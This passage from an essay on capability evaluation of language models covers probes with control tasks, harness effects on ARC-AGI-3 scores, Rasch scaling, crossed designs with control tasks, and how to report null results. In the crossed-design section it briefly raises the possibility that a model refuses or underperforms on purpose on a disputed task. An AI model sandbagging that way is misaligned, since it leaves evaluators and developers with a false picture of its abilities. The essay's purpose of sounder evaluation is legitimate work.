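1. Collect a few thousand programs, each with four candidate lines, and label each program with the position of the faulty line among the four.
2. Run the target model on every program and record its activations, the thousands of numbers that one layer of the network computes at one token, often the last.
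3. Train a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations for most of the programs. The target model itself doesn't change.
4. Test the classifier on the remaining programs.
5. Repeat this for other layers, since only some of them may hold the information. Then confirm the best layer on fresh programs.

If the classifier finds 80 per cent of the faults and guessing would find 25, the activations contain information about where the fault is.

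In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2024) trained probes on the base and chat versions of three models with seven or eight billion parameters, using sentence pairs such as "Mice are hurting a waiter" and "Mice was hurting a waiter". On syntax, the probes scored 97 per cent, while the models scored 56.1 per cent when prompted to choose the better sentence. Comparing the probabilities of the sentences gave scores between the two. The chat versions answered the grammar prompts better than the base versions, but the probes did about equally well on both. He, Nie and colleagues conclude that the models know more grammar than their answers show, and suggest treating internal readings as the ground truth for linguistic competence.

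These models are now old. The comparison also favoured the probes, because they were trained on labelled examples of the task, while the prompts contained none. Some of the 41-point gap may therefore come from what the probes learned in training.

### What the probe may have learned by itself

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to check for this. The researcher gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, then trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The model has no information about these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them.

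For the faulty programs, the evaluator could assign each function name a random number from 1 to 4 and train a second probe to predict it. Suppose the original probe finds 80 per cent of the faults. If the second probe predicts 78 per cent of the random numbers correctly, this kind of probe can learn almost any set of labels, so the original probe's success is weak evidence about the model. If the second probe predicts only 30 per cent correctly, the model's activations probably make the faults easy to find.

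He and colleagues used a different check. They replaced the activations for each sentence with a fixed random vector, trained the probe again, and lowered its original score if it also did well on the random vectors. With an original score $S$ and a random-vector score $B$, their correction simplifies to

$$S_{\text{corrected}} = 2S(1-B)$$

A probe that scores 0.9 keeps its full score if $B$ is 0.5 (chance) but drops to 0.72 if $B$ is 0.6. This check detects a probe that recognises individual sentences. It can't detect a probe that learns the grammar from the words recorded in the activations, because a random vector contains no information about the words in a sentence. The activations of an untrained network would be a stricter comparison because they do depend on the words.

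Even if the model itself computed the location of the fault, later parts of the network may not use it, in which case the probe can find the faulty line but the model can't. The evaluator can test this by altering the activations so that the probe reads line 22 instead of line 14, then checking whether the model becomes more likely to answer 22. This test still requires an interface that can register the change in the answer, so it doesn't fully avoid the original problem. If the harness strips out the line breaks, for example, the model may have no meaningful line number to give.

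In Ferrara's experiment, a probe detected alterations that the untrained models failed to report, and training then taught one model to report them. A successful probe is therefore a good reason to try other prompts or further training, but it doesn't show that the model can do the task.

### When a low reading can't show absence

A probe can also miss information that is present, for instance by reading the wrong layer or token. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a case in which a positive control revealed this kind of failure.

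The study was about whether a model's decision to refuse a request is related to its representation of morality. Researchers often represent a concept as a direction, which is the average of the activations for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it. Several moral directions span a small subspace. The test measures how much of another direction lies inside that subspace, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). A low value for the refusal direction would suggest that refusal has little to do with morality.

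Reblitz-Richardson first ran the test on directions already known to be moral, leaving each one out of the subspace it was tested against. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, at the token just before the model's reply, these directions scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions (0.557). Because the test didn't distinguish known moral directions from random ones at this token, a low score for refusal there can't show that refusal is unrelated to morality.

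The test fails because the activations at this token vary along only about 15 effective dimensions. If a subspace has $k$ dimensions and the activations have $d$, a random direction typically scores about

$$\sqrt{k/d}$$

With 3 moral dimensions out of 14.7, a random direction would typically score 0.45, about what the known moral directions scored. With 1,000 dimensions it would score only 0.05, and a score of 0.45 would be striking. The moral directions scored below the 95th percentile of random directions, which only one random direction in 20 exceeds. Reblitz-Richardson describes this as scoring below random directions, but the moral directions' scores are typical of random ones, which is enough to make the test useless at this token.

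The same test failed for a different reason in Qwen2.5-7B. One dimension accounted for 59 per cent of the variance in the activations, so nearly all the random directions pointed along it, and the threshold, their 95th percentile, rose to 0.92. Rescaling every dimension to the same variance fixes that problem, but it barely helped OLMo, where the threshold fell only from 0.557 to 0.52.

All this evidence comes from one research programme, which established each failure on only one or two of its four models, and other groups haven't yet replicated it. Even without knowing how common such failures are, evaluators can check a probe before concluding from it that a model lacks some information. They can test whether the same kind of probe, at the same layer and token, finds something known to be present.

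### Allowing finer answers

An internal reading can also look better than another method only because it may give a finer-grained answer. *Exposure is not manifestation* (Shin, 2026) compared two ways of detecting traits such as flattery in 720 language-model replies. In one, a small auditor model read each reply, and a classifier made a prediction from the auditor's activations. In the other, a frontier model judged the reply. Both methods had to detect whether the prompt given to the model that wrote the reply had encouraged the trait, and whether the trait appeared in the reply. An automatic judge found the trait in only 61.4 per cent of the replies to prompts that encouraged it.

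The table uses the same measure as Ferrara, here the probability that a method scores a reply with the property above one without it.

| Permitted output | Prompt encouraged the trait: internal reading | Prompt encouraged the trait: judge | Trait appears: internal reading | Trait appears: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the reading, yes or no for the judge | 0.804 | 0.718 | 0.690 | 0.811 |
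| Score for both | 0.804 | 0.834 | 0.690 | 0.958 |
| Yes or no for both | 0.736 | 0.718 | 0.660 | 0.811 |

In the first row, the internal reading seems better at detecting the prompt, but when both methods are limited to the same outputs, the difference is small enough to be due to chance. A judge that can only answer yes or no gives the same answer to a clear case and a doubtful one, and it loses half a point each time this produces a tie between a reply with the property and one without it. In the second row, Shin also asked the judge a separate question about each property, so the finer scale may not explain the whole improvement.

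The judge was better in every row at detecting whether the trait appeared. But a single automatic judge produced the labels, so this lead may partly reflect agreement between two similar models. For the faulty programs, an evaluator who compares a probe's probabilities with the model's one-letter answers could make the same mistake as someone who looked only at the first row.

### Two scores for one model

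Changing the harness can affect a score even more than changing the permitted outputs. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small games that come without instructions, so the player must discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with a human, and a model can reach 100 per cent only if it finishes every level about as efficiently as the human baseline.

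The foundation that runs the benchmark tested OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses in September 2026. The Standard harness shows the model its past observations and visible replies, discards its hidden reasoning after each action, and drops the oldest turns when the history becomes too long. It also invites the model to write down anything it wants to remember. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the hidden reasoning and condenses old turns instead of dropping them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results:

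| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different effort settings, but the gap is still about 36 points when both harnesses use maximum effort. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

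OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement presents the 99.9 per cent score as reaching the benchmark's ceiling. OpenAI had already argued in July that the official harness hid its models' abilities. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games after similar changes. OpenAI explains that its models are trained and deployed with access to their earlier reasoning, so when a harness discards that reasoning, they have to work out the game again at every move. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but the explanation is plausible, and the higher-scoring run used about a sixth as many output tokens.

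François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted much of this argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allows general settings that every customer can use. He conceded that comparisons may be unequal if companies use different settings, and asked for clear reporting of settings and costs. ARC Prize still defends the Standard harness because it gives every model the same minimal interface, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

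The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that an assembled system scored 99.9 per cent, while OpenAI sells a model. It also notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which used the Standard harness. Comparing 62.7 per cent with 7.8 per cent is fairer.

However, 62.7 per cent is also the score of a system, because the Standard harness builds the prompts and decides what the model may remember. Together, the two figures show that Astra can learn unfamiliar games very well if the harness preserves its earlier work, but much less reliably if it has to depend on the notes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter supplies memory but not the rules of a game, which the model still has to discover. The higher figure matters more to someone worried about misuse.

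### Which part of the harness matters

*When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, October 2026) breaks down the gap between the two harnesses, using Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games. The Provider Adapter scored 63 points higher than the Standard harness. The table shows how much of this gap each combination recovered.

| Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Hidden reasoning kept | Share of the gap recovered |
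|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Yes | No | 0% (Standard) |
| Summarised | Yes | No | 86% |
| Summarised | No | No | 43% |
| Summarised | No | Yes | 100% (Provider Adapter) |

Most of the improvement therefore didn't require keeping the model's hidden reasoning. Notes and retained reasoning seem partly interchangeable, perhaps because either can preserve what the model has concluded about the game. Astra's 96.7 per cent with no reasoning effort fits this, since the model presumably had little hidden reasoning to keep. But each combination had only one counted run per game, so these shares are rough.

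Lencevicius also tested memory in a simpler setting. A model saw a fact early in an episode and later had to choose it from ten options, after the harness had dropped the turn containing it. The low-cost model gpt-6-luna succeeded in all 200 episodes where it could look the fact up again, but in only 15 of the 200 where it couldn't, which is about chance. With the full history, gpt-6-luna succeeded every time in both conditions. A small model from another company, claude-haiku-5-5, succeeded in all 200 episodes with lookup and in none of the 200 without it. Without lookup, claude-haiku-5-5 never chose an option, while gpt-6-luna guessed, but both failed because they no longer had the fact.

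Inviting gpt-6-luna to take notes raised its score only to 28.5 per cent. The model wrote the fact in its notes in only 21.5 per cent of episodes, but it chose correctly in all of those. An evaluator who saw only the low score might have concluded that the model couldn't use the fact, when the problem was that it usually hadn't written the fact down.

### A million moves of Tower of Hanoi

A harness can supply more than memory. In 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. Shojaee and colleagues had seen accuracy collapse at about eight disks when models had to write the whole solution at once. Meyerson's team asked for one move per call, giving the model the current position and the rule for choosing the next move. They sampled several answers for each move and accepted one when it led the others by enough votes.

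Voting can make an unreliable model very reliable. Suppose each answer is right with probability $p$, the errors are independent, and every wrong answer names the same wrong move. If the harness accepts the first move to lead by $k$ votes, it accepts the right one with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}$$

At a $p$ of 0.99, a model without voting has about a 0.003 per cent chance of getting 1,023 moves right. If a move must lead by three votes to be accepted, the chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is about 34 per cent, and with a lead of four it is about 99 per cent. These are illustrative calculations, not the measured accuracy of Meyerson's models. If the model makes the same mistake every time in some position, more votes won't help.

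In this system, the model contributes one correct step at a time. The prompt supplies the strategy, and the harness divides the puzzle, tracks the position, and removes most errors. A short conventional program could replace the model and apply the same strategy perfectly. The million moves therefore show that the system can carry out a very long procedure, but not that the model could plan the solution or write it out unaided.

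### Changing the model and keeping the harness

An evaluator can find out how much capability a harness supplies by running a much weaker model in it, or by replacing the model with random choices among the permitted actions. The scores below are invented.

| What is tested | Mostly the model | Unclear | Mostly the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model, old harness | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weaker model, old harness | 0 | 0 | 0 |
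| Target model, new harness | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Weaker model, new harness | 5 | 65 | 65 |
| Random choices, new harness | 0 | 0 | 60 |

In the "mostly the model" column, the new harness helps only a model that contributes something the weaker one lacks. In the "unclear" column, the harness may have made the task easy, or the weaker model may have had the capability too. In the last column, random choices do almost as well as either model, so a model has to contribute very little.

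*MedicalHarness* (2026) gives a formal version of this comparison for medical tasks. It divides the variation in scores into the effect of the model, the effect of the harness, their interaction, and differences between repeated runs. The interaction is the part of a score that the average effects of the model and the harness don't explain. The study then combines the harness effect and the interaction into a "harness share". This share is 70 per cent for the four model scores in the "mostly the model" column and 99.9 per cent for those in the "unclear" column. The interaction alone distinguishes the two columns much better, at 30 per cent and 0.1 per cent respectively. An evaluator who wants to know whether a harness reveals or supplies an ability should therefore report the interaction separately.

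The ARC-AGI-3 results allow a rough version of the test. With settings similar to the Provider Adapter's, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3 per cent, far below Astra's 99.9 per cent, so those settings alone can't account for all of Astra's score. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI ran Sol on the public games and ARC Prize reported Astra's score on a semi-private set.

Results from a more elaborate harness are harder to interpret. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. They report scores of about 99 per cent for a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13.33 per cent on the same games with the official harness. The models discovered the rules using a method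 the harness supplied. ARC Prize hasn't verified these scores, and Zeng and colleagues reran games with low scores and kept the better result, which inflates the scores somewhat. Running a much weaker model in the same harness would help show how much the method contributes.

Sometimes a harness or prompt contains the solution. The software company Agno reports that a smaller Gemini model rose from 37.33 to 96.42 after receiving notes from GPT-5.6, which had already played. These are the vendor's own figures, and they show that the smaller model could use the notes, not that it could have discovered their contents. New games can test whether the harness supplied the solution. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game with a handmade harness, but 0 per cent on an unfamiliar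 one. The harness probably contained the knowledge needed to solve the familiar game.

An evaluator can also remove the information that the model needs and leave everything else unchanged. Lencevicius removed the fact that gpt-6-luna had to remember. The model was then right in 19 of 160 episodes, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing, so the harness wasn't supplying the answer. When the harness repeated the fact just before the question, the model was right in all 160.

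Weaker models are an imperfect control because they may gain more or less from a harness for unrelated reasons. In *MuninAI* (2026), one harness raised the scores of two Qwen models by 0.533 and 0.487 but raised gpt-oss's score by only 0.156. It also nearly removed a difference in how often the two Qwen models declined to answer, so behaviour measured inside the harness partly reflects the harness. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran each model in seven harnesses. On one measure, weaker models' scores varied more between harnesses (a correlation of −0.73), but the share of tasks with full credit showed almost no such pattern (+0.16). A weaker model may also be unable to use a tool that would have solved most of the task for the target. The evaluator should therefore try several weaker models, and check that each can operate the harness on an easy task before counting its failure as evidence that the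 target's success came from its own capability.

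## A design that separates the model's limit from the panel's

More failures by the target model cannot reveal whether the limit belongs to the model or to the panel. The Rasch model, a formula that psychologists use to score examinations, makes the reason precise. It gives each model an ability $\theta$ and each item a difficulty $\beta$, and sets the probability of success to

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

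An item here is a task presented through one interface, so an interface that fails to record some correct answers makes its items harder. A model passes an item half the time when its ability equals the item's difficulty, and each further unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

The scores depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change them. A weak model with an ability of −5 passes items of difficulty 0 about 0.7 per cent of the time. A capable model with an ability of 2 passes at the same rate if a faulty panel raises the difficulty to 7.

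A target model that has failed every trial causes a further problem. The probability of *n* failures in a row is

$$\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{\theta-\beta}}\right)^{n}$$

The likelihood keeps rising as $\theta$ falls, so no finite ability fits the data best. Software that reports one must be relying on a prior, an assumption about which abilities are likely. Suppose a model fails 40 trials on an item of difficulty 0. With a prior centred on 0 and a standard deviation of 3, the most probable ability is about −4.4, which implies a success rate of 1.2 per cent. With the same failures but a standard deviation of 1, it is about −2.6, which implies 6.6 per cent.

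### Nine models that fix the scale

Other models can supply the missing information. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, present a method called Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which works like this:

1. They build 500 items for each of four skills, such as following instructions or keeping to a correct answer under pressure. Most items combine a plain request with additions that make it harder.
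2. Nine reference models attempt the items, up to 40 times each.
3. They keep an item only if at least one reference model passes it in 20 to 80 per cent of trials.
4. They estimate all the abilities and difficulties together, and fix the scale by requiring the nine abilities to add up to zero.
5. They give items to a new model, hold the difficulties fixed, and estimate only the new model's ability.

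The third step keeps between 183 and 416 items per skill. It removes every impossible item, because all nine reference models fail it every time, but it also removes sound items that are too hard for all nine. If a new model is far better or worse than the reference models, the method searches for items that the new model passes about half the time, then runs the nine reference models on them. Without those reference runs, the new model's ability and the new items' difficulty could shift together freely.

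The reference models show that the items are not too hard in general. They can't show that an interface isn't unusually hard for the target. To allow for this, one would have to replace $\theta-\beta$ in the formula with

$$\theta - \beta - \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the extra difficulty that this interface causes for this model. The ordinary Rasch model has no such term, so it counts any handicap as low ability.

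Wang and colleagues checked how often replies hit the length limit. In 35 of the 36 combinations of model and skill, cut-off replies could have changed the pass rate by less than four percentage points. The exception was Qwen3-30B-A3B on refusing harmful requests, where they could have changed it by ten points. This model sometimes got stuck producing accent marks until it hit the limit. Wang and colleagues treat this as a failure of the model rather than of the limit. That is reasonable for a claim about how the model behaves in use, but getting stuck is a different failure from complying with a harmful request.

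The reported margins of error don't cover such problems. The method estimated the ability of the model phi-4 at 2.26 using all the original items and at 2.80 using only those chosen during the adaptive test. The standard errors were 0.026 and 0.048, far smaller than the gap between the estimates. Standard errors measure the noise from a limited number of trials, so more trials would shrink them but wouldn't correct a handicap or a biased judge.

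### Two models, two tasks, every interface

To separate a handicap from low ability, the evaluator needs a task on which the target model's ability isn't in doubt. The crossed design therefore has the target and a reference model each attempt both the disputed task and an easier control task through every interface.

The control task should keep everything about the original task except the need for the capability in question. For the faulty programs, the evaluator can keep the programs and answer format but ask which line contains a given word. With tool calls, the prompt can name the faulty line and its replacement, so the model only has to make the edit before the tests run. If the harness strips the line breaks, both controls should fail.

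The table gives the verdict for one interface when the target has failed the disputed task. It assumes we know, from evidence outside this panel, that both models can do the control task.

| Reference model, disputed task | Reference model, control task | Target model, control task | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Limit of the target on this task |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | Fault specific to the target |
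| Fail | Pass | Pass | Undecided: the task may be broken, or too hard for both models |
| Fail | Pass | Fail | Fault specific to the target, and the disputed task may also be broken |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | Panel fault |
| Fail | Fail | Pass | Undecided: the reference model can't use this interface |
| Pass | Fail | Pass or fail | Undecided: something is wrong with the control task |

The outside evidence matters most when the target fails the control task. Without it, the evaluator can't rule out that the target is too weak for both tasks, and might blame the interface for the target's own limit.

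### A worked case

Suppose the evaluator runs 100 programs through the free-text interface and gets these invented counts:

| | Disputed task | Control task |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 64 | 97 |
| Target model | 0 | 95 |

The failure is due to a limit of the target on this task. By the Rasch formula, the target is about 0.5 units behind the reference model on the control task. If it were equally far behind on the disputed task, it should have found about 51 faults. The 0.5 figure is a rough estimate because the control scores are so close to 100 per cent, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact gap. Even if the true control rates were 99 per cent for the reference model and 90 per cent for the target, the target should have found about 14 faults, and the chance of finding none would be less than one in a million.

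If only one cell changed, so that the target passed 2 control items instead of 95, the verdict would become a fault specific to the target, and its zero on the disputed task would no longer be evidence of incapability. An evaluator who had run only the disputed task would have seen 64 and 0 in both cases.

Suppose instead that the control score is back at 95 but the reference model also scores 0 on the disputed task. The result is then undecided, and the obvious next check is a reference solution.

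The evaluator then repeats this for the other four interfaces. Suppose the results from multiple choice, log-probabilities and the internal probe also point to a limit of the target, but the target fails the control task with tool calls. The evaluator should set the tool-call score aside and report a limit on the four remaining interfaces. If the target passed the disputed task on even one interface, and the result held on fresh programs, that would overturn the verdict.

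The crossed design makes it less likely that a shared fault explains the zeros. In the earlier example where most of the likely faults would stop every model, the reference model's success lowered the probability that the target was capable from 9.3 to 2.4 per cent. If the target's own control would expose three quarters of the faults specific to the target, passing that control lowers the probability to 0.8 per cent.

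The remaining quarter are faults that appear only when the target is given the disputed task. The target may refuse, underperform on purpose, or need more space than the control task requires. A closer control helps here too. It could require an equally long answer, or be worded so that it also sounds like a search for security holes.

### Finding the stage that fails

After concluding that the panel is faulty, the evaluator can look for the fault by swapping one component at a time while keeping the input fixed. The fixed input is a stored reply when testing a parser or grader, and the same list of tasks when testing a prompt template. Single swaps aren't always enough. Replacing only the tool-call template or only the parser, for example, left the score at zero. Five components with two versions each give 32 combinations. Testing only the original setup, all single swaps and all pairs reduces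 that to 16, but would miss a fault in three components at once.

Sorting the failures can suggest which component to swap. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* labels each test item by the operation that solves it and, separately, by the required form of the answer. In one case, further training had cut a model's score on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, by almost half, to 25.14. The model often gave the right answer and then kept writing. Its developers had accidentally kept it from learning the end-of-text marker during that training. After they fixed this and repeated the training on the same data, the model scored 66.44, higher than before the drop.

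In the other case, the same procedure pointed to a real weakness in the model. The model solved none of the AIME 2026 problems in 128 attempts at each, and its failures clustered around certain combinations of operations, such as tracking constraints while counting cases. Training on those combinations raised its score to 26.67 per cent. This result supports the diagnosis, though the training may have brought out some existing skill as well as teaching new ones.

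The evaluator can also supply the intermediate steps of a problem and see whether the model finishes it. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*. They divided ten complex tasks into 46 steps and tested 12 models that handle images as well as text. For each step that depends on earlier ones, the prompt contained correct answers to the earlier steps, wrong answers, or no answers. The table shows average accuracy on the dependent steps.

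| Type of step | Nothing supplied | Correct answers supplied | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 59% | 80% | 51% |
| Spatial | 56% | 67% | 25% |
| Temporal | 46% | 61% | 28% |
| Cognitive | 41% | 72% | 54% |

Without help, the models look weakest at cognitive steps. But more than half of their errors on those steps disappear when the earlier answers are right, so mistakes in earlier steps caused them. Most of the spatial and temporal errors remain, which is better evidence of a limit in those skills.

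Testing each step on its own doesn't reliably identify which step causes a model to fail. In one six-step task, models were least accurate on the fifth step, but supplying the answer to the second raised final accuracy from 27 to 65 per cent. Across the tasks, supplying the single most helpful answer gave 84 per cent of the gain from supplying all of them. Choosing that answer after seeing the results may inflate the figure. Still, on tasks with many earlier steps, the most helpful answer gave 76 per cent of the gain, while the answer to the step with the lowest accuracy gave 36 per cent.

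Giving models wrong earlier answers was a necessary control. Ten of the 12 models did better on cognitive steps with wrong earlier answers than with none, perhaps because even a wrong answer shows how to divide up the problem. Part of the gain from correct answers may therefore not depend on their being correct. The comparison between correct and wrong answers is also flawed because Hu and colleagues often drew the correct answer on the image as well, but gave wrong answers only as text.

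For the faulty programs, the evaluator could supply the value of every variable after each line. These values must not reveal the answer, as they would if they stopped at the faulty line. If the model's score rises from 0 to 60 with the correct values and stays near 0 with wrong ones, the model can recognise a fault but can't trace a program. The original verdict is still correct, because the model can't find faults unaided. But the evaluator now knows that tracing causes the failure, and a user might remove the limit by giving the model a tool for running code.

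### What to check first and when to stop

Some of these checks take minutes and others take weeks. A sensible order is:

| Check | What it costs | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Read full prompts and about 20 stored replies | Reading time | Missing instructions, cut-off replies, refusals |
| Score the stored replies again with a corrected parser and grader | Almost nothing | Correct answers that the software lost |
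| Run a reference solution and a deliberately wrong one | A few hours per task | Impossible tasks, a grader that passes or fails everything |
| Run the target on the control task | A few dozen runs | Faults specific to the target |
| Run the reference model on both tasks | A few hundred runs | Faults that affect every model |
| Swap components and raise the budget | Hundreds or thousands of runs | The component or limit responsible |
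| Supply intermediate steps, right and wrong | The same, plus expert-written answers | The step that fails |
| Train the target or build a stronger harness | Days or weeks | An ability that prompts don't bring out |

A fault near the top of the table can make everything below it worthless, which is another reason to start there. After repairing an interface, the evaluator should repeat all four runs of the crossed design through it, because the repair may have introduced a new fault or revealed the answer.

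The evaluator should decide when to stop before seeing any results. Otherwise they may be tempted to stop at the first zero if they want one, or to keep changing the prompt until something succeeds. If each prompt has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, 20 independent prompts have a 64 per cent chance of at least one false success. A fixed plan might allow ten prompts on 50 practice programs, then test the best one once on 100 fresh programs.

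Wang and colleagues set such a rule for their items. Each reference model makes 14 attempts, and they drop an item if every model has either failed all 14 or passed all 14. The other items get 26 more attempts. This saved 15 per cent of the runs on average. They chose 14 because a model with a true pass rate of 20 per cent would fail all 14 only 4.4 per cent of the time. The rule would work poorly for a rare but dangerous ability, because a model that succeeds on 2 per cent of attempts would fail all 14 about three times in four. An evaluator would need 149 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing that model succeed at least once.

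### How to word the result

A result should state what the evaluator did not detect, through which interfaces, and how large an ability the test could have missed. For the worked case, the report could read:

> Model T (version of 3 September 2026, reasoning on) found none of 100 faulty lines in free text and scored at chance in multiple choice, log-probabilities and an internal probe. It had one attempt per program and 8,000 tokens, and it could not run code. In free text, a reference model found 64 of the faults, and Model T passed 95 of 100 control items. If a model could solve 1.6 per cent of such programs, the free-text test would have an 80 per cent chance of recording at least one success. For multiple choice to have the same chance of detecting the ability, the model would have to solve 15 per cent. The result does not cover tool calls, where Model T failed the control task.

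Published evaluations rarely come close to this. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models, published between January 2022 and April 2026. Only 18.4 per cent of the papers they could read in full give the date of the evaluation. Among full papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2 per cent state whether it was on. Yet an estimated 52.5 per cent of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested.

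The models in these papers are also often well behind the best available. On an index where Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart, the median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the leader at the time. That figure depends partly on estimated dates. In the 746 papers that give an evaluation date and tested a model scored on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points.

Gringras and Salahshoor describe a hypothetical paper that tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search and concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper repeats the conclusion, and a doctor reasonably believes it. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist to keep details such as the model and its settings attached to the claim. They also caution that a model's distance from the frontier doesn't show that a paper's conclusion is wrong, because they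 reran none of the evaluations. A newer model with better tools might fail at diagnosis too.

### What each mistake costs

What to do with the result depends on the cost of being wrong. Let $p$ be the remaining probability that the target is capable, $a$ the cost of wrongly treating it as incapable, and $b$ the cost of wrongly treating it as capable. Treating it as incapable has the lower expected cost only if

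$$p < \frac{b}{a+b}$$

Suppose the capability is finding security holes that criminals could exploit. If the developer wrongly treats the model as incapable, it may release the model without safeguards. The opposite mistake leads to unnecessary restrictions and delay. If the first mistake is 100 times as harmful as the second, $p$ must be below about 1 per cent to justify treating the model as incapable. The 9.3 per cent that remained after five bare failures is far too high, and so is the 2.4 per cent after the reference model's success. The full crossed design brings $p$ down to 0.8 per cent, just below the limit.

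For a hospital choosing a diagnostic assistant, the opposite mistake is worse. Relying on a model that can't diagnose may harm patients, while rejecting a capable model means doing without a useful tool. If relying on an incapable model is ten times as bad, the hospital should treat the model as incapable unless it is at least 91 per cent sure that the model can diagnose. Five bare failures would be more than enough to justify rejecting it.

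The consequences of being wrong should affect the decision, but not how the report describes the evidence. A developer and a hospital can read the same report, agree that the result is undecided, and still act differently. The developer should keep its safeguards in place, and the hospital should not yet rely on the model.
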